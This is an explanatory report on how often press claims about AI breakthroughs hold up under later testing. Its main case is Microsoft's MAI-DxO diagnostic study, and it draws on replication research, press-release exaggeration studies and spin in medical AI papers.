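# How well press reports of AI breakthroughs predict later replicated real-world performance

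## What a headline claim asserts and how it can be tested

News outlets and technology companies regularly announce that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has outperformed doctors, discovered new materials or solved a problem that mathematicians could not. A headline claim is the main assertion about the system in such a story, press release or announcement. Further evidence sometimes arrives months or years later, when a second hospital tries the diagnostic system, a chemist repeats the synthesis, a mathematician finds a gap in the proof, or customers learn whether the product helps. Comparing the early claims with the later evidence gives a track record that helps people forecast what AI will be able to do or decide whether to pay for it. Nobody appears to have scored a representative sample of AI news stories in this way, so the record consists of partial samples and selected cases.

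### Six assertions in one headline

In June 2025 Microsoft AI presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The Decoder reported in *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* that the system offered "four times the diagnostic accuracy of experienced physicians".

The figure comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system attempting a case began with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions, ordered tests and committed to a diagnosis. One language model answered the requests using the full case file, and another graded the final diagnosis against the published one. MAI-DxO is a language model (OpenAI's o3, in the main version)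 prompted to play a panel of five doctors who debate each step. It diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while 21 British and American generalist doctors averaged 20%.

A reader of the headline "Four times as accurate as doctors" is likely to infer at least six things: that the measured result is correct, that the comparison with doctors was fair, that the achievement is new, that the AI did it without decisive human help, that the system would work elsewhere, and that it benefits someone. Any of these can be true while another is false.

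The measurement itself looks sound. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and mostly agreed with the automated grader. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for the machine's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The team also kept the 56 newest cases hidden until it had finished designing the system, and the scores held up on those cases. This is evidence against leakage, in which information about the right answers reaches a model through its data. Many benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare AI systems, are checked less thoroughly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used benchmark set-ups for AI agents and reports that nobody has assessed the grading step of any of them in a way that would let a reader interpret a score of 82% as 82% of the intended ability.

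The fairness of the comparison is harder to judge. A comparator is the person, method or older system that researchers measure the AI against, and here it was a generalist without books, colleagues or a search engine. Nori and colleagues banned these aids because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. But a doctor with a baffling patient looks things up and often refers the patient to a specialist. Microsoft's later paper, published in *Science* in October 2026, included doctors who could consult references. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives their score, along with results on a new set of 325 emergency department records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds the score for doctors without references.

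| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 79.9% | 19.9% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 61 | about 3.7 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 34 | 1.7 |

In the 2026 study, letting the doctors use their books lowered the ratio of the AI's accuracy to theirs from about 3.7 to 2.3, with no change in the AI. Journalists could therefore report the same study with quite different numbers. Revell (2026) used "more than twice as accurate" in the Fox Business article *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. The South Korean reporter 박 (2026) led with 3.7 times in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The subheading also applied that multiple to emergencies, for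 which the article itself gives 1.7. Some coverage was careful. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), a reposted Fox News story, warned near the top that the research was a simulation and that the doctors were not specialists working together.

The headlines left out a second comparator in the 2025 paper, the plain o3 model. With a minimal prompt and no panel of simulated doctors, o3 scored 78.6%. Adding the panel raised that to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and only a version that pooled several panels did clearly better, at 85.5%. The panel's main benefit was lower cost, with one version matching o3's accuracy while cutting the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to about $2,400. So the evidence that a language model beats unaided generalists on these cases is much stronger than the evidence that Microsoft's design diagnoses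 better than o3 alone.

Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one thing people assume it has: a meaningful margin, consistency across tasks, or a lead that remains when a dataset is removed.

Testing a claim of novelty requires a search of earlier work, because accuracy figures don't measure novelty. Nori and colleagues trace computer programs for step-by-step diagnosis back to the 1960s and present only the benchmark and the panel as new. The distinction between correctness and novelty is even clearer in mathematics, where a correct proof may already have been published. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, lists verifying correctness and confirming originality as separate tasks that remain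 with the human researcher.

"Without human help" comes in degrees. On the scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system at level 0 performs only the calculations and searches that people request. At level 3 it selects and runs experiments to investigate a question that people have set, and at level 5 it finds and pursues important problems with no human intervention in the discovery. The scale measures intervention rather than merit, so a result at any level could be trivial or major. As of May 2026, according to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), AI still mostly either assisted a human lead or carried out work for people to verify. MAI-DxO chose its own questions and tests, but physicians had helped design it, and the findings it received came largely from records that doctors had written.

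Nori and colleagues said they did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday conditions. The journal picks its teaching cases for difficulty, and none of the patients is healthy. The emergency records are closer to everyday conditions. On them, the system's score was nearly the same as on the journal cases, while the doctors did much better. Both sets are still simulations built from old records, and neither contains evidence that a patient fared better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. 박 reported that it had begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned, with no start date.

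### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

The missing healthy patients matter for a further reason. A system that sees only sick people can never raise a false alarm, and Nori and colleagues could not measure how often theirs would. Medical researchers therefore report two numbers. Take an invented test on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
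| Test positive | 80 | 90 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test identifies as healthy, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The share of people testing positive who are actually ill is a different quantity, which also depends on how common the disease is. Either sensitivity or specificity is easy to raise on its own. For example, a test that labels everyone ill has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

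Most AI systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off detects more illness but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented test gives only a yes or a no, so some pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. The ill patient ranks higher in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs and the two tie in 26%, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen cut-off, a system can keep a good AUROC at a new hospital even if its sensitivity at the original cut-off falls sharply.

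### The sequence of tests

A medical claim usually starts with an internal test, which uses data from the same source as the data used to build the system. Next comes external validation, in which the developers stop changing the system and someone tests it on data from a different hospital, population or laboratory. How different the data must be is a matter of judgement. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a review of AI that reads tumour scans, external validation supports a claim of general performance only if the new data differ substantially, for example in the make of scanner, the imaging protocol, the patients or the health system. A test involving two similar teaching hospitals may therefore not be enough to support such a claim.

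Both of those tests can use old records. In a prospective evaluation, by contrast, the system makes predictions on cases as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. Hospitals often begin silently, with the predictions hidden from staff. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a silent run also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the volume of alerts would make the system unworkable. A silent run cannot show a benefit, because nobody acts on the output, so a press release can accurately call an evaluation "prospective" even if it did not test whether the system helps.

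Testing a claim of benefit requires showing the output to clinicians and seeing what changes, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance decides which patients or clinics get the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a six-stage path of this kind for heart drugs. It includes a small study of how clinicians use the tool before the trial and continued surveillance afterwards, since practice changes and performance drifts. Routine use is the last test and often the slowest. In gallbladder surgery, for example, software can highlight the anatomy that a surgeon must not cut. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, better recognition cannot be assumed to reduce injuries, and because major bile duct injuries are rare, establishing whether it does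 will probably take many hospitals and long follow-up.

The order of the stages is a convention. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* cautions against treating the stages as one hierarchy for every application, because software that outlines a tumour needs different evidence from software that recommends a treatment.

In laboratory science, the counterpart of external validation is an independent synthesis or experiment. Another group follows the published recipe and checks with its own instruments whether the product is what the first group claimed. Reanalysing the original measurements takes less work and is sometimes enough to test the claim. Whether the material is useful has to be tested later.

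Mathematicians can test a claim by checking its proof. Experts read the argument, or someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, whose software verifies every step against the rules of logic. A proof that passes leaves essentially no doubt about its steps, which is more certainty than any clinical trial can provide about a drug. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they cared about, and the check doesn't establish whether the result is new or who did the work.

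For general-purpose AI, the nearest equivalent is an independent retest, in which an outside organisation runs the model on the same tasks or on fresh ones. The score may differ even if nobody cheated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that results depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) and how much computing power the model may use for each answer, and that these settings often differ from those in the products people use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), standard benchmarks often overestimate practical usefulness, and researchers have begun to test models on economically valuable tasks and remote jobs instead. Performance in paid work is about the closest equivalent this field has to routine use in medicine.

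### Three ways to score a claim afterwards

A replication is a new test of the same claim, on new data or in a new experiment, by the same people or by others. There are three ways to score a claim once it has been replicated. The simplest is to record whether the new test confirmed it. The others are to measure how much the effect shrank and to check whether the benefit appeared once people used the system.

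MAI-DxO fares differently under each standard. The 2026 results confirm the claim that the system diagnoses hard cases better than generalists do, on both the emergency records and the journal cases, though the same company ran both tests. How much this advantage shrank depends on the measure. Between the 2025 test and the 2026 comparison with references, the gap fell from 60 points to 47, or by about a fifth, while the ratio fell from 4.0 to 2.3, or by more than two fifths. The system's own accuracy did not fall. There are no results yet on benefit in use, so the system has neither passed nor failed that standard.

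A yes-or-no score is easy to count across hundreds of claims, but a result that kept a tenth of its original size scores the same as one that kept all of it, and a small replication can miss a real effect by chance. Calculating shrinkage requires two tests that measure the same thing, which is rare when the second team changes the comparator. Benefit in use is what patients and buyers care about, but it is the hardest standard to meet, because a perfectly accurate system can fail it if staff ignore the alerts or no treatment exists. Two honest reviewers using different measures could report very different success rates for the same claims.

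### Famous failures and missing retests

Two selection problems affect the whole record, and one is that people remember spectacular failures. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a disconnect between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness across 28 documented deployments. The paper is about generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, but its cases include two systems that are not generative, Epic's sepsis alarm and COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Both are notorious, which is probably why they were included. A collection like this is good evidence of how systems fail, but very weak evidence of how often they do.

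Many claims are never retested. Suppose companies make 100 claims, outside teams retest 20 of them, and 10 hold up. The success rate among the retested claims is 50%, but among all 100 it could be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the other 80. The direction of the error is hard to guess, because claims go untested for opposite reasons. A company may quietly drop a product that disappointed, or refuse outsiders access to it. A newer model may replace the old one before anyone checks it. Or the product may work so well that no one thinks confirming it is worth a paper. Researchers could avoid selecting claims by their outcomes if they drew their sample before the outcomes were known. To deal with the missing retests, they would have to run them themselves.

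## News coverage and replication across science

Researchers in biomedicine and psychology have enough retests to score large numbers of claims covered in the news. None of the claims they scored concerns AI, but the results are still relevant to AI news because they show what happens when journalists choose which findings to report, and some of their reasons for choosing apply in any field.

### Newspaper stories about the causes of disease

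*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined 4,723 studies, each linking a risk factor or biological marker to one of 12 diseases, such as breast cancer or schizophrenia. The studies came from meta-analyses, which pool the research on a question into one estimate, reported in 306 articles. The researchers searched English-language newspapers for the month after each study appeared and found coverage of 156.

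It then compared each covered study with the pooled estimate. A study counted as confirmed if both showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction and the study's effect was no more than twice the pooled one, or if neither showed a significant effect. By that standard, the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of the 156 studies, or 48.7%.

The rate varied a good deal by type of study. Lifestyle studies concern things people can choose, such as smoking, while the others concern factors such as genes and brain scans.

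| Studies that newspapers covered | Confirmed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First study of a non-lifestyle factor | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Later study of a non-lifestyle factor | 29 of 45 | 64% |
| Lifestyle study, first or later | 31 of 63 | 49% |

Meta-analyses often failed to confirm first studies, even those in prestigious journals. Among non-lifestyle studies that appeared in *Nature*, *Science* or three leading medical journals and were covered by newspapers, meta-analyses confirmed 41% of first studies and 88% of later ones, though there were only 17 later studies. Yet newspapers covered 13.1% of first non-lifestyle studies and only 1.2% of later ones. They covered none of the 174 first studies that found no effect.

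Newspapers ran 234 articles on 35 first studies that meta-analyses later disconfirmed, but only four articles reported that an earlier claim had failed. All four were about a 2003 paper in *Science* that linked a gene to depression in people who live through stressful events. Newspapers ran 50 articles on that paper and none on the eleven later studies that failed to replicate the link. The four articles appeared in 2009, when a meta-analysis contradicted the original finding. Counting corrections in a newspaper archive would therefore greatly underestimate how many claims had failed.

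*Scientific Uncertainty in the Press* (Smith, Boraud and colleagues, 2018), by largely the same team, examined 426 newspaper articles about 40 initial studies. Most of the articles made clear that the study was the first of its kind, but only 21% mentioned that other researchers needed to confirm it. Articles with that warning were less likely to have hyped headlines. After 2000, the warnings became rarer and hyped headlines became more common.

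The 48.7% is probably a little too high. When a paper reported several associations, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues scored the one with the strongest statistical support. Each study was also part of the pool it was compared with, which makes agreement slightly more likely. A bigger limitation is that the team did not report a confirmation rate for the thousands of studies that newspapers ignored, so the result shows that covered claims often fail but not that they fail more often than the rest.

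### Media attention and psychology papers

*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) estimated the chance of replication for 14,126 papers, including those without media coverage. The sample was nearly everything that six leading psychology journals published over 20 years. Repeating that many experiments was impractical, so the team trained a machine learning model on the text of 388 studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate, and used it to make the estimates. Papers with more media attention had lower estimated chances of replicating. Citation counts were unrelated to the estimates.

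Yang's explanation, given in the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, is that surprising results replicate less often and reporters are more likely to cover them.

Two groups objected to the model. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers, plus three papers with contradictory labels. Duplicates can cause leakage, because the same paper may appear in both the training and test data. But when they removed these entries and retuned the model, its AUROC was 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 that Wu and colleagues had reported, so the duplicates do not explain the model's apparent skill.

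More damagingly, they also found that the model's predictions followed features of writing style, such as the number of nouns, that have no obvious bearing on whether an experiment is sound. Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) also challenged the method in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. An accompanying essay, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, sets out their objection that the 14,126 papers came from journals and subfields very different from those in the training set, and that such models often lose accuracy when the data change even a little.

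Later work gives more reason to doubt the general approach. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems to predict how experts would judge a claim's replicability. None of them distinguished claims that replicated from claims that did not.

The remaining evidence is a correlation between media attention and a model's score, which neither critique retested. If reporters favour topics or journals whose house style the model scores lower, the correlation could appear even when the covered papers are no less reliable. Its direction fits the press's preference for first studies in biomedicine, and Yang's explanation is plausible. The correlation is weak evidence that covered papers are less likely to replicate, and it provides no usable failure rate.

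Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues provide a baseline that does not depend on news coverage. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, they reran the tests behind 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications succeeded for 55.1% of the claims and, after weighting for papers with several claims, 49.3% of the papers. The rate for papers is almost identical to the 48.7% for newspaper-covered disease studies. The fields and definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the similarity is a good reason not to blame journalists for the whole failure rate.

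### Why the best result shrinks

The effects in that project also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues point out that some decline was to be expected, because they had replicated only positive results. Choosing results because they are impressive also means choosing some that were lucky.

Suppose that ten teams each build a diagnostic system and that all ten systems are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80. Each team tests its system on about 100 ill and 100 healthy patients. With that many patients the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is about 0.03. Some teams will get 0.77 and others 0.83. The highest of ten such scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

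0.80 + 1.54 × 0.03 ≈ 0.846

The team with the highest score issues the press release. When another group retests its system on new patients, the score averages 0.80. The announced score was biased only because it was chosen for being the highest. Nobody cheated, and each team's measurement was unbiased.

The size of the drop depends on how many teams compete and how large their tests are. It also depends on whether some systems really are better than others. These are averages for independent tests with normally distributed errors:

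| Situation | Best reported AUROC | Same system on retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 equally good systems, standard error 0.03 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| 10 equally good systems, standard error 0.03 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| 100 equally good systems, standard error 0.03 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 10 equally good systems, standard error 0.01 | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| 10 systems of varying quality, standard error 0.03 | 0.865 | 0.833 |

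In the last row, the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.80, the same as that of the chance error. The winner leads partly because it is better and partly by luck, so it keeps half of its lead on retest. The share of the lead that survives is the variance in true quality divided by the total variance, here 0.0009 / 0.0018. A moderate drop on retest is therefore normal even for a system that is truly the best of its group, and does not necessarily mean that anyone misreported the first result or that the new patients were harder to diagnose.

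Newspapers then select again from the published results. The results of the teams that got 0.77 are like the 174 null studies that no newspaper covered, except that these teams might not publish at all.

### Exaggeration in press releases

Claims can also become exaggerated between the research paper and the news story. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the underlying journal articles and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it gave stronger advice than the article, presented the article's correlation as a cause, or applied its animal result to people. Depending on the type of exaggeration, 33% to 40% of the releases contained it. Because the comparison starts from the article, it misses any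 spin (wording that makes a result look stronger or more widely applicable than the data show) in the article itself.

Some of the same researchers repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) confirmed two of the three original links between releases and news. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated, depending on whether the press release did.

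| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The failure on advice may come from how exaggeration was defined. If a study found that chocolate eaters had less disease, and a press officer added a reminder not to overindulge, the coders had to count the reminder as exaggeration. The other two results are about as stable as results in this kind of research get. They are correlations, so they can't prove the press release caused the story's wording. But most journalists writing from a restrained release did not add these exaggerations.

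It is less clear whether exaggeration increases coverage. Neither British study found that exaggerated releases attracted significantly more coverage, but Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 releases by Schat and colleagues, which found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that releases overstated causation less often after the academic study. The share of releases that applied animal results to people also fell, from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the 2014–15 sample. British universities had by then promised to be more open about their animal research.

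For AI news, it makes sense to compare the announcement with the paper before blaming the journalist. This isn't possible when a company announces a product without publishing a paper.

### The tone of AI news

Research on AI journalism has mostly measured tone. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen makes the common complaint that reporting tends to follow industry sources and often takes claims at face value.

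*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) partly supports that complaint. It covers 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained no grandiose language, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than hype. About 57% described AI as working well, and 53% mentioned its shortcomings.

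Tone varied widely with the choice of sources, however. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 46% of those that also quoted other sources and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the subject, since articles about a product launch and about police surveillance call for different sources. But a reader can check an article's sources in a minute, and a quarter of the articles quoted only people with a stake.

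*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. It estimated that 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13–15% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American outlets were more negative in general, and 41% of their stories on other subjects were negative, so their AI coverage was slightly less negative than their other news.

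Other samples vary in how positive the coverage is. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* examined ten articles from each of four European countries. Of the 40 articles, 28 were positive or mainly positive, and 16 offered no range of perspectives. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, describes coverage as more critical than people had assumed.

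An article's tone is a poor substitute for a measure of its accuracy, since a gloomy article about job losses may repeat an inflated test score and an enthusiastic one may be right. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* lists a frequent gap between what academic studies report and what news articles claim based on them, but it does not provide an error rate.

### Whether the failure rate carries over to AI

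The strongest reason to expect a similar record in AI is that results are selected for coverage in the same way. Many teams build systems for the same task, the best score is announced, and the press favours firsts. If a figure from Dumas-Mallet and colleagues is applied to AI, the 34% confirmation rate for all the first studies in their newspaper sample may suit a typical headline better than the overall 48.7%.

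Problems particular to AI research can also inflate results. In a survey of earlier reviews, Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in at least 294 studies across 17 fields that use machine learning. Those reviews were ones that had found errors, so the count is poor evidence of how common leakage is in the studies that reach the news. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed to beat older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a 2021 blog post, describes researchers' incentive to keep tuning their own model but not the one they compare it with.

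Citation studies are only weak evidence that news coverage favors replicable work, because citations reflect attention from researchers rather than reporters. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that citations either rise with replicability or are unrelated to it, and that in machine learning they are higher for papers that follow good practices such as sharing code. Wu and colleagues found that psychology papers with more media attention had lower estimated replicability, but they found no link between citations and estimated replicability in the same papers.

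Effect size is a better reason for optimism. Links between a single gene and a disease are usually small, so chance can easily create or hide one. Some AI results are much larger. In the worked example, luck added less than 0.05 to the best of ten scores, whereas Microsoft's MAI-DxO beat unaided doctors by 60 percentage points. Luck in choosing the winner can't explain a gap that large, but an unfair comparison could.

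Replication rates also depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The rule that a result may be up to twice the later estimate would be lenient for many AI scores. The system with a reported AUROC of 0.846 scored 0.80 on retest, so its advantage over chance fell from 0.346 to 0.30, which passes easily. But if the headline had been that it beat an older system with an AUROC of 0.82, the same drop would have reversed the claim. A failure rate for AI headlines would therefore depend heavily on how many of them compare systems and how close the compared scores are.

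A failed replication also means something different for AI claims, because the technology keeps changing. A gene is either linked to depression or it isn't, so a failed replication in 2009 counts against a claim from 2003. A company's AI system may fail its retest while a newer model does what reporters said the first one could. The first system's buyer has still lost money, but a forecaster who took the failure as evidence that AI could not do the task would have been wrong.

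## How papers and companies word AI diagnostic results

Medical AI papers often contain spin themselves, so a journalist who follows the paper closely can still publish an inflated claim.

### Claims of clinical usefulness

Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, looked for such wording in 423 medical AI studies from 2023.

| Wording or practice | Studies | Share |
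| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong statements in the body, such as "clearly shows" | 300 | 71% |
| Abstract's conclusion focuses selectively on significant results | 236 | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract, such as "might" or "very" | 203 | 48% |
| Recommends clinical use with no external validation in the same study | 101 | 24% |
| Leading words in the title | 38 | 9% |

Some of the wordings in the table are clear faults, and others are matters of taste. "Clearly shows" may be justified when a study finds a large, well-measured effect, and "might" usually weakens a claim, although Yuan and Tan count it among the words that subtly strengthen one. The 24% depends less on the coder's judgement, because the coder only had to check whether a study included a test on outside data. It may still be unfair to developers who published their external validation separately. One reviewer did the coding and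 a second recoded only the uncertain cases, so another team could get somewhat different numbers. Only 35% of the studies described the AI as superior to its comparator, so stories about AI outperforming the alternative draw on a minority of the research.

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, a 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Nagendran and colleagues, covered 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians at reading medical images. The abstracts of 61 studies described the AI as at least as good as the clinicians. Only nine of the studies were prospective, the typical comparison group had four experts, and fewer than half of the papers said further prospective studies or trials were needed.

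*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 newer studies of multimodal models, which combine several sources of data, such as a CT scan, blood tests and the patient's history. Of these studies, 81 came from an earlier systematic review and 96 from a probability sample of PubMed records from January 2025 to September 2026. The probability sample makes the percentages much more trustworthy than any count drawn from well-known cases.

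None of the 177 studies evaluated its model prospectively. Sixteen had recruited their patients prospectively, but the models made their predictions afterwards. A press officer could call any of those sixteen a prospective study, which would be true of the patient recruitment but not of the AI evaluation.

Yet 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the newer ones claimed that the model could be useful in the clinic or would improve care. Most were cautious, since Feng counted statements that a model "may" or "could" support decisions as claims of potential usefulness. Only 3.7% of the older studies and an estimated 13.7% of the newer ones firmly claimed that the model would improve care. That rise is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once Feng allowed for studies that PubMed had missed.

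Papers made cautious claims at almost the same rate regardless of how much evidence they had. Among the studies Feng found with neither a prospective evaluation nor any analysis of whether the model would lead to better decisions, about 85% still claimed usefulness or better care. An abstract's mention of potential clinical value is therefore a very poor indicator of how far anyone has tested the model.

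Studies were more likely to claim improved care if they included a decision-curve analysis or had confirmed the gain on outside data. A decision-curve analysis uses old records to calculate whether acting on a model's predictions at a given cut-off would do more good than harm. An estimated 32% of studies with this analysis claimed improved care, compared with 6.5% of those without it. The share was 24% among studies that had confirmed the gain on outside data and 8.7% among the rest. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but neither can show whether doctors would act on the predictions or whether patients would recover better.

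### Leaving out the strongest competitor

Feng's most useful finding is that the reported gain from combining data sources depends on which model is used for comparison. In an invented example, a model that combines a scan, blood tests and the patient's history has an AUROC of 0.85. On the same patients, a model using only the history scores 0.81, one using only blood tests scores 0.77, and one using only the scan scores 0.74. Combining the sources therefore adds 0.04 over the best single source. If the researchers never build the history-only model, the best remaining comparison is the blood-test model, and they report a gain of 0.08 without any number in their paper being wrong.

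Seventy-eight of the studies built a separate model for every source and reported the AUROCs Feng needed to calculate the effect of leaving out the best single-source model. The average gain over that model was 0.046. It would have been 0.108 if each study had left that model out.

That is the worst case for a single omission, since researchers will not always leave out the strongest competitor. Feng also calculated that the gain would have been 0.035 larger if each team had built only one single-source model, chosen at random. The real studies fit this estimate well. Those that had modelled every source reported an average gain of 0.046, and the others reported 0.080. Adjusting for test size, period and external validation reduced the difference to 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056). The studies differ in other ways too, so missing comparators may not explain all of the difference.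 Still, an inflation of about 0.03 is large when the typical gain is under 0.05.

Among 60 studies that included a model built only on structured clinical data, such as age and laboratory values, that model came first or tied for first in 27. Hospitals usually have this data already. A hospital deciding whether to pay for an extra scan therefore needs to see a comparison with this kind of model, which a paper can often omit without anyone noticing.

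Weak comparators also produce the most impressive gains:

| AUROC of the comparator | Studies | Median gain from combining sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 or lower | 16 | 0.127 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 45 | 0.046 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 48 | 0.042 |
| Above 0.90 | 18 | 0.023 |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that starts at an AUROC of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, and a comparator that scores low by chance makes the gain look bigger. The largest gain in the sample, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only comparator had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing. Reversing the comparator's predictions would have raised its AUROC to 0.74 and cut the gain to about 0.05.

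The multimodal model still beat its strongest available competitor in about 89% of the studies. Gains that researchers had confirmed on outside data were no smaller than the rest, although both models could still have lost accuracy at other hospitals. So extra data usually help in a fair comparison, but often by less than claimed. Fair comparisons are also becoming less common. The share of studies with a model for every data source fell from 69% in the older group to an estimated 46% in the newer one.

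### Microsoft's two announcements

The choice of baseline matters even more when the baseline is a doctor. This choice accounts for much of the difference between the headlines about Microsoft's MAI-DxO, but the company could also choose which version of its system to put first.

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues gave MAI-DxO's accuracy as 80%, four times the doctors' 20%. Microsoft AI opened its announcement with "up to 85%", the score of the version that pools several simulated panels, and called this more than four times the doctors' rate. Further down, it said MAI-DxO had "both higher diagnostic accuracy and lower overall testing costs than physicians". That is true of the version that scored 79.9%, whose tests and visits cost an estimated $2,400 per case, against $2,963 for the doctors. The version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184. A reader could easily think that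 one version had achieved both the top score and the low cost.

The expensive version of Microsoft's system did better than the doctors on cost per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900. The doctors' figure was higher because they got so few cases right.

Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI's headline score covers all 304. The AI did at least as well on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. The doctors had no time limit, but Microsoft had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They might have done better with more time. But even the best of them scored 41%, less than the 49% scored by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the simulated panel.

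Microsoft AI described its material as "real-world case records", which is accurate for the published cases but not for everything the participants saw. When a doctor or AI ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the language model answering requests invented a plausible result without marking it as invented. Nori and colleagues had found in pilot runs that participants could infer from a reply of "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the model's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis. The design therefore looks sensible for an exercise, but working through these 304 cases is different from diagnosing 304 patients.

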